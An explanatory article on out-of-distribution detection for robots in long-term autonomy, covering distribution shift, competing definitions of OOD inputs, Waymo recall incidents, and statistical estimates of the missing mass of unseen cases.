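# Out-of-distribution detection for robots in long-term autonomy

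## Robot classifiers and the assumption that the future resembles the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data used to train a machine-learning model. Robots rely on such models for much of their perception. A delivery robot or a driverless car, for example, uses them to turn camera images into labels such as "pedestrian" or "clear path" and then acts on those labels. The models tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data but can fail without warning on unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar inputs may never arise during an afternoon in a laboratory, but a robot that runs for a year in a city will almost certainly meet them.

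Roboticists call the second situation long-term autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to operation in complex real-world settings over weeks, months or years. The expected duration depends on the machine. NASA's Opportunity rover ran on Mars for more than ten years, whereas *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) sets the threshold for an indoor service robot at several weeks of continuous operation. The project's own robots, which patrolled offices and guided visitors in a care home, ran for 28 days at most. Hawes and colleagues thought it impossible to anticipate every situation such a robot may encounter.

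### From a camera image to an action

A classifier takes in an image, as pixel values or features computed from them, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list, with the probabilities summing to one. *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a vehicle that must decide whether something is in its path. Its classifier needs two classes, "object in the way" and "clear". Engineers collect images, people label them, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs fit the labels. The parameters then often stay fixed for as long as the robot operates, which *Towards Long-term Autonomy* (Yan, Sun and colleagues) calls offline learning.

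On the road the classifier is one link in a chain, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The camera delivers an image, the classifier returns a probability p that an object is in the way, a planner picks "stop" or "go", and low-level controllers carry out the choice. The planner can choose by expected cost. Let a needless stop cost 1, let driving into an object cost K, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Going then has an expected cost of K × p and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the vehicle should stop whenever p exceeds 1/(K + 1). With equal costs that threshold is 0.5. If a collision is three times as bad as a needless stop it falls to 0.25, and if 99 times as bad, to 0.01. (For automatic emergency braking in a car with a human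 driver, Grimmett and colleagues point out, the costs run the other way, because an unnecessary emergency stop is the worse outcome.)

All of this treats p as a real probability. Whether that is justified depends on how closely the images on the road resemble those in the training set.

### The i.i.d. assumption

The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of an image x and its correct label y. Under the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption, the training examples and all later examples are independent draws from this one distribution. "Identically distributed" means that the same p(x, y) applies to every example, so a given kind of street scene is as likely a year after deployment as it was during data collection. "Independent" means that one draw carries no information about the next, so a foggy image does not make fog more likely in the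 next image.

If both claims hold, engineers get a guarantee that doesn't require knowing how the classifier works inside. They keep part of the labelled data out of training and count the classifier's errors on it. The average error on this held-out set is an unbiased estimate of the average error in use, and its precision increases with the square root of the number of images. If a classifier gets 2 per cent of 10,000 held-out images wrong, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points, so the average error in use almost certainly lies between about 1.6 and 2.4 per cent.

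A test score meaningfully predicts a classifier's performance on a robot only if the test images and the robot's inputs are identically distributed. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) explain in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that developers usually obtain their test set by splitting one large dataset, so the training and test images share a distribution whatever the robot meets later. If the robot's inputs come from a different distribution, a larger test set of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without making it a better guide to the robot's performance.

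The loss of independence is a subtler problem, because the average error rate can be correct and still mislead. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vision model that learns from shuffled images of many trips in many kinds of weather, while the vehicle will probably meet only one kind on any one trip. With invented numbers, if the classifier gets 1 per cent of images wrong in clear air and 20 per cent wrong in fog, and one trip in twenty is foggy, its error rate over a year will be just under 2 per cent, matching the test result. But no single trip has that error rate, because the rate is 1 per cent on a clear trip and 20 per cent throughout a foggy one. The same problem can distort the test itself, because 10,000 consecutive video frames from a few drives hold far less information than 10,000 separate scenes.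 The margin calculated above would then be much too narrow.

Grimmett and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption "routinely violated in robotics". It usually comes with the closed-world assumption, that every input belongs to one of the classifier's classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates this second assumption with a model trained only on cats and dogs. Shown a fox, such a model must still divide a total probability of one between "cat" and "dog". The vehicle's classifier can assign whatever is not an object to "clear", but this works only if the training examples of "clear" represent every harmless thing the vehicle is likely to meet, and they rarely do.

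### Three ways the distribution can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data met in use. No model can cope with every such difference. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) makes the point that generalisation is impossible when the new distribution bears no resemblance to the old, so anyone who wants to reason about shifts has to say which kind they mean. The usual classification starts from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

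p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the three standard shifts, each of which changes one factor in a pair and leaves the other unchanged.

**Covariate shift** changes p(x), the distribution of inputs, but not p(y | x). (In statistics, a covariate is an input variable.) Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Trees look different in the dark, but the correct label is still "tree". Fog has the same effect, and training sets may contain almost none of it. Yan and colleagues report that only one of the 328,000 images in COCO, a widely used computer vision dataset, shows fog. The robot's own hardware can also cause covariate shift, for instance when a camera starts to blur or a sensor mount works loose.

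**Label shift** changes p(y), the frequency of each class, but does not change p(x | y), how each class looks. For example, a pedestrian detector might be moved to a country with more pedestrians. Pedestrians look the same as in training, but the classifier's probabilities are now wrong because the old frequency is built into them. Suppose an object was in the way in 10 per cent of the training images but is in the way in 30 per cent of images in the new place, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.005 that an object is in the way in some image. By Bayes' rule, the odds should rise by a factor of (0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9), or about 3.9, so the correct probability is about 0.019. A vehicle with a stopping threshold of 0.01 would keep driving when it should stop.

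**Concept shift** changes p(y | x) but not p(x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose actuators slowly wear out. Given the same state and command, a learned model of its motion still predicts a movement that the drone no longer makes. For a classifier, the cause may be a human decision, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* presents concept shift as a change in the definitions of the labels. If the owner of a delivery robot fits smaller wheels, a low kerb that used to count as "clear" becomes an obstacle, even though images of kerbs have not changed. Inspecting images alone therefore cannot reveal a pure concept shift, and detecting one requires information about the correct answers or about what happened when the robot acted.

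Real changes usually involve more than one type of shift. Nightfall, for example, changes both how the street looks and how many people are in it. Novel instances, which belong to classes absent from the training distribution, fit the scheme badly. Hodge and colleagues put new classes under label shift, while Valdenegro-Toro puts them under covariate shift. Neither quite fits the strict formulas, because a new class has zero probability under the training distribution, so there is no conditional distribution for it that could stay the same.

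### Precision and recall

Engineers commonly summarise a classifier like the vehicle's with two numbers. They first turn probabilities into plain answers, usually by reading p above 0.5 as "object". Precision is the share of "object" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the classifier found:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

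Precision and recall are calculated from counts of right and wrong answers, so they don't show how high or low the classifier's estimated probability of a pedestrian, p, was in each case. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 100 images that contain a pedestrian. Both find 80 and miss the same 20, and both raise the same number of false positives on other images, so they have the same precision and a recall of 80 per cent. On the 20 missed pedestrians, the first classifier returns p = 0.4 and the second returns p = 0.001. If a vehicle stops whenever p is above 0.01, it will stop for all 20 people with the first classifier and for none of them with the second.

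Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold does little to reveal overconfidence, because the curve depends only on the order in which the classifier ranks the images. A distortion that pushes every p towards 0 or 1 without changing the order turns low-confidence mistakes into high-confidence ones but leaves the curve unchanged.

### Score, threshold, false alarm and miss

An OOD detector is meant to catch such confident mistakes when they come from unfamiliar inputs. In its simplest form, it is another two-way classifier used alongside the first. Valdenegro-Toro writes it as a score s(x, f), computed from an input x and a trained model f, and a threshold λ. A higher score means the input looks less like the training data. The detector flags the input as out-of-distribution if s(x, f) ≥ λ and otherwise lets it through. The score need not be a probability or have an upper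 limit.

Such a detector can raise a false alarm by flagging an in-distribution input, or miss an OOD input by letting it through. (A miss here is different from a missed pedestrian, since the classifier may still give the right answer for an input that the detector should have flagged.) Raising λ produces fewer false alarms and more misses, lowering it does the reverse, and only a better score can reduce both. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) write that a monitor makes a working system less available for its job when it rejects valid inputs and less safe when it accepts hazardous ones. For this reason, Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, and they don't count "a robust OOD detector" as a requirement.

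Measuring either rate takes a set of test inputs that somebody has already sorted into "in" and "out".

### Two views of what "out-of-distribution" means

There is no agreed rule for deciding which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Sinha and colleagues observe that authors often leave their definition implicit and that it varies with the application. Many count only new classes, according to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), while others include changes of style, context or domain even when the classes stay the same. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, defines an OOD input as one from a distribution other than the training distribution, but what "distribution" refers to depends on the application.

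Guérin and colleagues show the difficulty by brightening a set of small photographs step by step. Their classifier is right on 94 per cent of the original images, 80 per cent at brightness factor 2, 55 per cent at factor 3 and 38 per cent at factor 4. No step marks the point at which the images leave the distribution. At factor 2 they are visibly altered, but the classifier still labels most of them correctly. A picture of a dinosaur is easier to judge out-of-distribution if the classifier has no dinosaur class, since any answer it gives would be wrong. They argue that, strictly speaking, only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.

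Sinha and colleagues sort the competing definitions into two views. In the distributional view, data are OOD when the distribution in use differs from the training distribution. This view suits statements about populations, such as the average error of a fleet of vehicles after winter sets in, but it is awkward for a single image, which might have come from either distribution. The other view, which they call functional uncertainty, concerns a particular trained model and its domain of competence, meaning the inputs for which its individual predictions deserve confidence. Outside that domain, the problem may be epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more relevant data could reduce.

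The same image can be out-of-distribution under one view but not the other. An image of a pedestrian under a street lamp is out-of-distribution for a vehicle trained on daytime images, but if the classifier still recognises the pedestrian easily, the image is within its competence. An image of someone crouching beside a parked car at noon, on a street where engineers collected training data, belongs to the training distribution, but the classifier may fail on it if the training set has only one or two such cases. Competence also depends on the model, so two classifiers trained on identical images can be competent on different inputs.

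Which view is more useful also depends on what the robot does with the answer. Sinha and colleagues compare a drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away with one that fails to detect a nearby tree. Both are perception errors, but the second is much more likely to end in a collision. The competence view is more useful for a vehicle choosing between "stop" and "go", because the vehicle must act on a single image and each possible mistake has consequences.

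## Why robots that keep working keep meeting rare and new things

A robot can leave its domain of competence for at least four reasons. It may run long enough to meet very rare events that were always possible (exposure). It may meet a kind of thing that was in no training set, because the possible kinds are endless (open classes). The world or the robot may have changed since engineers collected the data (change). Its inputs may also come in runs of similar cases, partly because of its own actions (dependence). Exposure doesn't require distribution shift, so a robot would still leave its domain of competence even in a town that never changed.

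### Exposure

Suppose a horse gets loose on the road once in every ten million miles of driving. A car that covers 50,000 miles a year will meet one about every 200 years, and its chance of meeting one in a ten-year working life is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 per cent. A fleet of 4,000 such cars drives 200 million miles a year and will meet about 20, so the company that runs it will deal with loose horses routinely, even though any one driver can reasonably ignore the possibility.

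These mileages are realistic. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimates that the fleet has 2,000 vehicles and drives about two million miles a week. That is roughly 52,000 miles per car per year, and at that rate an event that occurs once every ten million miles would happen somewhere in the fleet every five weeks on average. NHTSA had only one media report of a violation, but it inferred from the mileage and its contact with Waymo that other similar incidents had probably already happened.

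Exposure matters more when there are many kinds of rare event. If there are 1,000 kinds, each as infrequent as the loose horse, then one or another of them turns up every 10,000 miles. A single car now meets about five a year, nearly always of different kinds. This is the long tail. A test drive of a million miles would include about 100 such events and would still miss about 905 of the 1,000 kinds altogether. (Statisticians call the total probability of the kinds that a sample lacks its missing mass.)

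Research robots have not run nearly far enough to measure events like these. The STRANDS robots of Hawes and colleagues operated for a combined 104 days over four deployments and covered 116 km. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that four CoBots, service robots that worked in buildings at Carnegie Mellon University, passed 1,000 km in November 2014. But if a given kind of failure never occurs in 1,000 km, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it happens less than about once in 330 km, assuming independent events. Long deployments like these are good evidence that a robot can cope with everyday variety over months, but they provide almost no evidence about rare events.

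If more exposure were the only cause, incidents should rise in proportion to miles driven. A jump in incidents per mile means something else has happened as well.

### Open classes

A pedestrian detector usually has a catch-all "background" class, much like "clear" in the vehicle's classifier. The class gives every image a correct label, but nobody can list everything that belongs in it. Its distribution is a mixture:

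p(x | background) = Σₖ qₖ p(x | k)

Here k runs over kinds of thing (such as lamp posts, dogs and shop windows), qₖ is the share of background images that show kind k, and p(x | k) describes how that kind looks. The classifier learns to separate pedestrians from the kinds in its training images. It labels anything else as pedestrian or background using whichever features it learned. If those features are "upright, with two legs", it will label a shop mannequin on the pavement as a pedestrian and may miss a person carrying a mattress.

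The mixture also lets us distinguish rare instances from novel ones. A rare kind has a small but positive qₖ in the training distribution, whereas a novel kind has a qₖ of zero. A pavement robot that went on sale after data collection ended is novel. A child who runs into the road from behind a double-parked SUV is a rare case. NHTSA is investigating a collision of this kind, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 and, by Waymo's account, caused minor injuries. Nothing in the scene was a new kind of object or event, although the known facts don't establish how well Waymo's training data covered such scenes.

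A training set cannot show whether a kind missing from it is rare or novel. If N background images are drawn independently, a kind that makes up a share q of the background has a (1 − q)^N chance of never appearing. With a million images, a one-in-a-million kind is absent 37 per cent of the time and a one-in-ten-million kind 90 per cent of the time. A novel kind is always absent, so the classifier has no examples of it, just as it has none of a rare kind that the sample missed.

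A longer list of classes would not cover every unusual scene, because familiar things can appear in new combinations. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of somebody walking down the street with a disco ball. "Pedestrian" is already on the list, and "disco ball" could be added, but the scene is odd because the two appear together. Fifty kinds of carried object, twenty postures and ten kinds of lighting already make 10,000 combinations, without counting clothing or what stands behind the person. Olson thinks that trying to collect all such cases fails because "the long tail is so darn long". He is promoting a competing approach, based on systems that reason about how people behave, but the counting argument holds whether or not that approach works.

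### Whether a rare case counts as out-of-distribution

Under the distributional view, a rare instance from the training distribution is in-distribution, but it may still lie outside the model's competence. Sinha and colleagues also distinguish anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs that are dissimilar to the training data. Many people call this OOD detection too, although many of its methods don't model the training distribution. Some methods measure an input's distance to the training examples, often in the network's learned feature space, and others estimate how probable the input is.

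That leaves three definitions in circulation, and they disagree about quite ordinary cases:

| Case | Drawn from a different distribution? | Unlike the training examples? | Beyond the model's competence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A loose horse, possible during data collection but never photographed | No | Yes | Depends on the model's answer |
| A new car model that looks much like older ones | Yes | No | Probably not |
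| A pedestrian half hidden by a van, common in training but often missed | No | No | Yes |

The choice of definition affects measured performance. If a detector flags the horse, this counts as a false alarm when OOD is defined by the distribution, but as a success when it is defined by similarity to the training examples. The distinction between rare and novel also matters to engineers, who can in principle collect more images of loose horses from the same streets but can't collect images of a product that nobody has made yet.

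### Change

Yan and colleagues sort changes in a robot's surroundings by speed and regularity. Pedestrians move quickly, a building's layout changes slowly, day and night alternate regularly, and people's clothing varies at random. Surroundings also differ when a robot moves to a new place, since people walk at a different pace in a supermarket than in a hospital. They argue that, in theory, no static model can fully adapt to all this variation.

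Seasonal change can badly disrupt vision-based localisation, in which a robot works out where it is by matching camera images to stored ones. Milford and Wyeth (2012), in *SeqSLAM*, tested localisation with car-mounted cameras on routes driven by day and in the middle of the night, in clear weather and very heavy rain, and in opposite seasons. FAB-MAP, then one of the most successful methods, relied on matching distinctive visual features and failed. SeqSLAM compared short sequences of images, so that a run of weak matches in the right order could identify a place that no single image could. With every reported match correct (100 per cent precision), it recognised up to 60 per cent of the route (recall), a large improvement that still left at least two-fifths of a previously driven road unrecognised.

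Seasons are hard to classify as change, though, because they recur. Whether winter is a distribution shift depends on how long data collection lasted. If engineers collect images only from June to August, a snowy street in January comes from a different distribution, but if they collect for a full year, it is a less common part of the training distribution. The same applies to any regular change. As Yan and colleagues note, a robot can learn that a corridor gets crowded at certain hours, even if it can't predict each person's path.

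Other changes run in one direction, and no amount of past data covers them. A city turns an ordinary lane into a bus lane, builders close a footpath, a manufacturer launches a new kind of scooter, or a camera lens gets scratched. Wear inside the robot may be the easiest of these to follow. Yan and colleagues observe that data from sensors that measure the robot itself, such as its battery health, are easier to interpret than images of the outside world.

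The robot's software also belongs in this category, because an update can change how a vehicle responds to a scene that has looked the same for decades.

### Dependence

If one trip in twenty is foggy, as in the earlier example, a robot that makes one trip a day has a chance of 0.95^30, or 21 per cent, of meeting no fog at all in its first 30 days. By then it may have processed millions of images without error, and its operators may feel that they have tested it thoroughly. The count of images matters little here, since as far as fog is concerned they have 30 observations. (Anyone who runs a statistical test on such data has to allow for this.)

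A robot's actions affect what it sees next, so it can meet unfamiliar inputs even when the world has not changed. For example, a vehicle's training images may all come from careful human drivers who kept to the middle of the lane. If a small steering error takes the vehicle towards the kerb, its camera shows the road from an angle those drivers never recorded. The model is then more likely to make another error, which takes the vehicle further out. Better coverage of streets, seasons and pedestrians would not prevent this, because the training data would still lack the views that follow from the model's own mistakes.

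The same feedback can also help, because a robot that is unsure about an object can move and look again. Yan and colleagues describe a system that plans its next views of a cluttered scene to identify the uncertain objects. It recognised them faster and with fewer views than a passive camera would. *SeqSLAM* also benefits from the dependence between images, since it works only because consecutive images come from neighbouring places.

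Incidents are also correlated across the vehicles in a fleet. Cars running the same software tend to respond the same way to the same scene, so one badly placed row of cones can cause several incidents in an afternoon.

### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 record contains examples of all this. Much of it is public because a company that recalls a vehicle system has to file a description of the defect with NHTSA. For Waymo, a recall generally means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. The filings describe what the cars did and sometimes why, but they don't include the training data or the perception system's moment-by-moment outputs, so you can't tell from them whether an OOD detector missed something.

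One recall shows how misleading that assumption could be. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit and responded badly to a hazard it had recognised. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected potentially untraversable water and proceeded at reduced speed.

Waymo's trouble with closed lanes is a less clear-cut case. *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* (Knutsson) reports that the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into pre-planned construction zones in Phoenix, Arizona, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The April and May dates come from Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part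 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events. In June it installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car down near them. Its cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It complained of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California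 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second freeway halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A new recall of 4,488 vehicles followed, which Waymo announced while still working on the remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these closed-lane incidents.

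Roadworks are a clear case of change because they rearrange a road that the car may have driven the day before. Exposure probably contributed too, but nobody can check whether incidents simply rose with mileage unless Waymo publishes its freeway miles. The evidence for dependence is stronger, because the events came in clusters. If the fleet had averaged one incursion a week and the incursions had been independent, the chance of seven or more on a given day would have been about two in ten billion. More likely, cars with the same software met the same closure or very similar ones. Open classes seem to have contributed little, because cones and closure signs are standard objects.

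Even so, the record does not show what went wrong inside the cars. For the May events, Waymo blamed the software for wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If a car recognised the zone but drove in to avoid something else, its perception may have worked correctly and the input may have been familiar. For the autumn events, Waymo has referred publicly only to unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

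### Police officers as traffic signals

On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report based on NHTSA's recall notice, reports that a car with software from before 17 September 2026 might stop for an officer's hand signals and then fail to remain stopped. The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

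If the car lost sight of the officer, as that account suggests, dependence is the best fit. Once a passing van hides the officer, the camera may show an ordinary junction, perhaps with a green light. Nothing in that image would cause a detector that examines each image separately to flag it. The correct action depends on the officer's signal a few seconds earlier, which a model that treats images as independent draws ignores. It isn't public whether Waymo's software lost track of the officer or kept track and wrongly concluded that the instruction had lapsed.

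On Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to overtake during a California Highway Patrol "traffic break" and, by Rivers' account, briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that a crew can clear the road ahead. As with the disco ball, the objects were familiar but their arrangement was unusual, and here the arrangement also imposed a temporary rule. Waymo has not disclosed whether its training distribution included traffic breaks, so this one could have been either rare or novel for its software. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but worked out what to do on first encountering one.

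### School buses

Tech Brew points out that school buses are too common to count as edge cases. Nothing unfamiliar on the road caused the first group of violations. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off.

Waymo traced the behaviour to its own software. Its cars had long had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software in a car waiting for a school bus could determine that the car was in the bus's way and should move on. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025),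 adding that the older features had not caused the problem before the August release. Its engineers found the fault while investigating a rise in the rate of such events. Exposure therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because a change to the robot itself caused the behaviour.

Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes one in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No",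 and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

None of the four causes explains that event well. The car stopped and asked for help, which is roughly what an unsure robot should do, and then a person gave it the wrong answer. This doesn't explain why the car needed help with a common sight in good light. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

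What happened that morning may not explain the other violations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta six. These may not all stem from the fault that Waymo repaired. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA had asked the company about any case of passing a bus that was loading, unloading or preparing to do either. That covers much more than stopping and then setting off too early.

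Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential. Without that total and the matching mileage, outsiders can't tell whether violations per mile fell after the fix while the fleet drove more, or whether the fix did little.

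## What larger training sets leave unseen or unlearned

More training data is the obvious remedy for rare cases, and it does help. Grimmett and colleagues argue that it can never be a complete remedy. They do so in a single sentence, while explaining why they trained their detectors on only 200 or 250 images of the target object and 500 of the background. Larger training sets make low-probability catastrophic events less common, they write, but "will never be able to eliminate them". Written out as premises, with the steps they leave implicit, the argument is:

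1. A robot that works for years meets so many cases that even very improbable kinds turn up in noticeable numbers.
2. Every training set is finite and lacks some of the kinds of case that the robot can meet.
3. Enlarging the training set lowers the total probability of the missing kinds but never brings it to zero.
4. A classifier is more likely to be wrong about a case unlike its training data, and it may be wrong with high confidence.
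5. Some confident errors are very costly.

No training set is therefore large enough to rule out serious errors over a long working life, so a classifier should make mistakes only when its uncertainty is high. The loose horse illustrates premise 1, and premise 4 depends on how well classifiers generalise. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about sampling, a problem that Alan Turing's codebreakers faced during the Second World War.

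### Missing mass and how to estimate it

Imagine that an engineer has sorted everything a robot can encounter into kinds, and that kind k makes up a share pₖ of all encounters. A training set of n independent encounters lacks kind k with probability (1 − pₖ)ⁿ, and whenever it does, that kind adds pₖ to the missing mass. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, therefore write the expected missing mass as a sum over kinds:

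expected missing mass = Σₖ pₖ (1 − pₖ)ⁿ

A very simple learner has the same error rate. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses this learner, which stores the label of every kind it has seen, recalls it when that kind recurs, and fails on any new kind.

Nobody knows the true values of pₖ, but Turing's team developed a way to estimate the missing mass without them while deciphering Enigma. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the number of encounters, n. If a robot has logged 10,000 encounters and 120 kinds appear once each, the estimate is 120/10,000, so about 1.2 per cent of new encounters should be of a kind not in the log.

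This works because each encounter in the log can be treated as if it came after the other 9,999. Its kind is missing from the others only if it appeared exactly once, so 120 of the 10,000 encounters would have been new. Each comparison uses a log that is one encounter short, which makes the estimate slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

The estimate gives the total probability of the missing kinds but not their number, which affects how much collecting more data would help. The missing 1.2 per cent might consist of 120 kinds that each turn up once in 10,000 encounters, in which case another 10,000 encounters would reduce it to about 0.44 per cent. If it consists of 12,000 one-in-a-million kinds instead, the same number of encounters would reduce it only to 1.19 per cent. The number of kinds that appear exactly twice helps to distinguish these possibilities. We should expect about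 60 if the missing kinds are one-in-10,000 events, but probably one or none if they are one-in-a-million events.

Good-Turing is less reliable when the missing mass is tiny. An error of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters if the true figure is 1.2 per cent, but it makes the estimate useless if the true figure is one in a million. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can keep the error small relative to the missing mass for every distribution. Good-Turing can for distributions that roughly follow a power law, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that it converges on these at almost the best possible rate. It therefore works well on long-tailed distributions, which are the ones roboticists worry about.

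Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so counting each one as a separate encounter can make the estimate much too low. If a dog crosses the road in 300 frames, it counts as a kind that appeared 300 times rather than once. Almost nothing appears exactly once in such a log, so the estimate falls towards zero.

Missing mass also measures only how probable unseen events are, not how much harm they would cause. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. He puts the odds of winning the Powerball grand prize at 1 in 292 million. A sample of a million tickets has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including a winner, so payout estimates from that sample would almost certainly omit the largest prize.

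### How quickly the missing mass falls

For premise 3, theRATE at which the missing mass falls is important, and it depends on the list of kinds. If there are K equally likely kinds, the expected missing mass after n encounters is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−n/K). With 1,000 kinds, it is 37 per cent after 1,000 encounters, 0.005 per cent after 10,000 and about two in a billion after 20,000. Eventually every kind has appeared and the missing mass is zero, so "never" is wrong for a short list like this.

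Even when the number of kinds is finite, encountering them all can take a very long time. If the rarest kind has a probability of one in ten million, the expected missing mass may not begin its fast exponential fall until the training set holds well over ten million encounters. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for K kinds with any probabilities, the expected missing mass after n encounters is at most K/(e × n) once n exceeds K. This bound falls only tenfold when the data increase tenfold. They also show that it cannot be much improved, because for every such n, some assignment of probabilities to the K kinds comes close to it.

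Now suppose that the list never ends and that the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/k². The probabilities must sum to one, so pₖ is about 0.61/k². After n encounters, most kinds with a probability well above 1/n have appeared and most with a probability well below 1/n have not. The dividing line is where 0.61/k² equals 1/n, so k = √(0.61n), which is about 78 when n is 10,000. The kinds beyond rank 78 have a combined probability of about 0.61/78, or 0.8 per cent, which is a rough estimate of the missing mass. A more careful calculation gives 0.69 per cent. The dividing rank grows with the square root of n, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts the missing mass only about tenfold.

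Hutter derives the general rule. If pₖ is proportional to 1/k^(1+a), the missing mass falls in proportion to n^(−a/(1+a)). Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, obtains the same exponent and points out that researchers had already found it in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work. The smaller a is, the less extra data helps:

| Probabilities of the kinds | Missing mass after 1,000 encounters | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
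| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 equally likely kinds | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0 |
| Proportional to 1/k² | 2.2% | 0.69% | 0.07% |
| Proportional to 1/k^1.1 | 60% | 48% | 32% |

Neural networks can follow the same rule as lookup tables. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied classification on synthetic data whose features follow a power law. After a long initial phase, the network's error fell with the exponent a/(1+a). The rule did not hold when the task was to predict the next item in a sequence, where the distribution of features had no effect on how fast the error eventually fell.

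It is still unclear which row of the table comes closest to a city street. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a slide about the real world. Novikov shows that three mechanisms produce indistinguishable power-law curves, and a long tail of situations is only one of them, so the shape of a classifier's learning curve can't settle the question.

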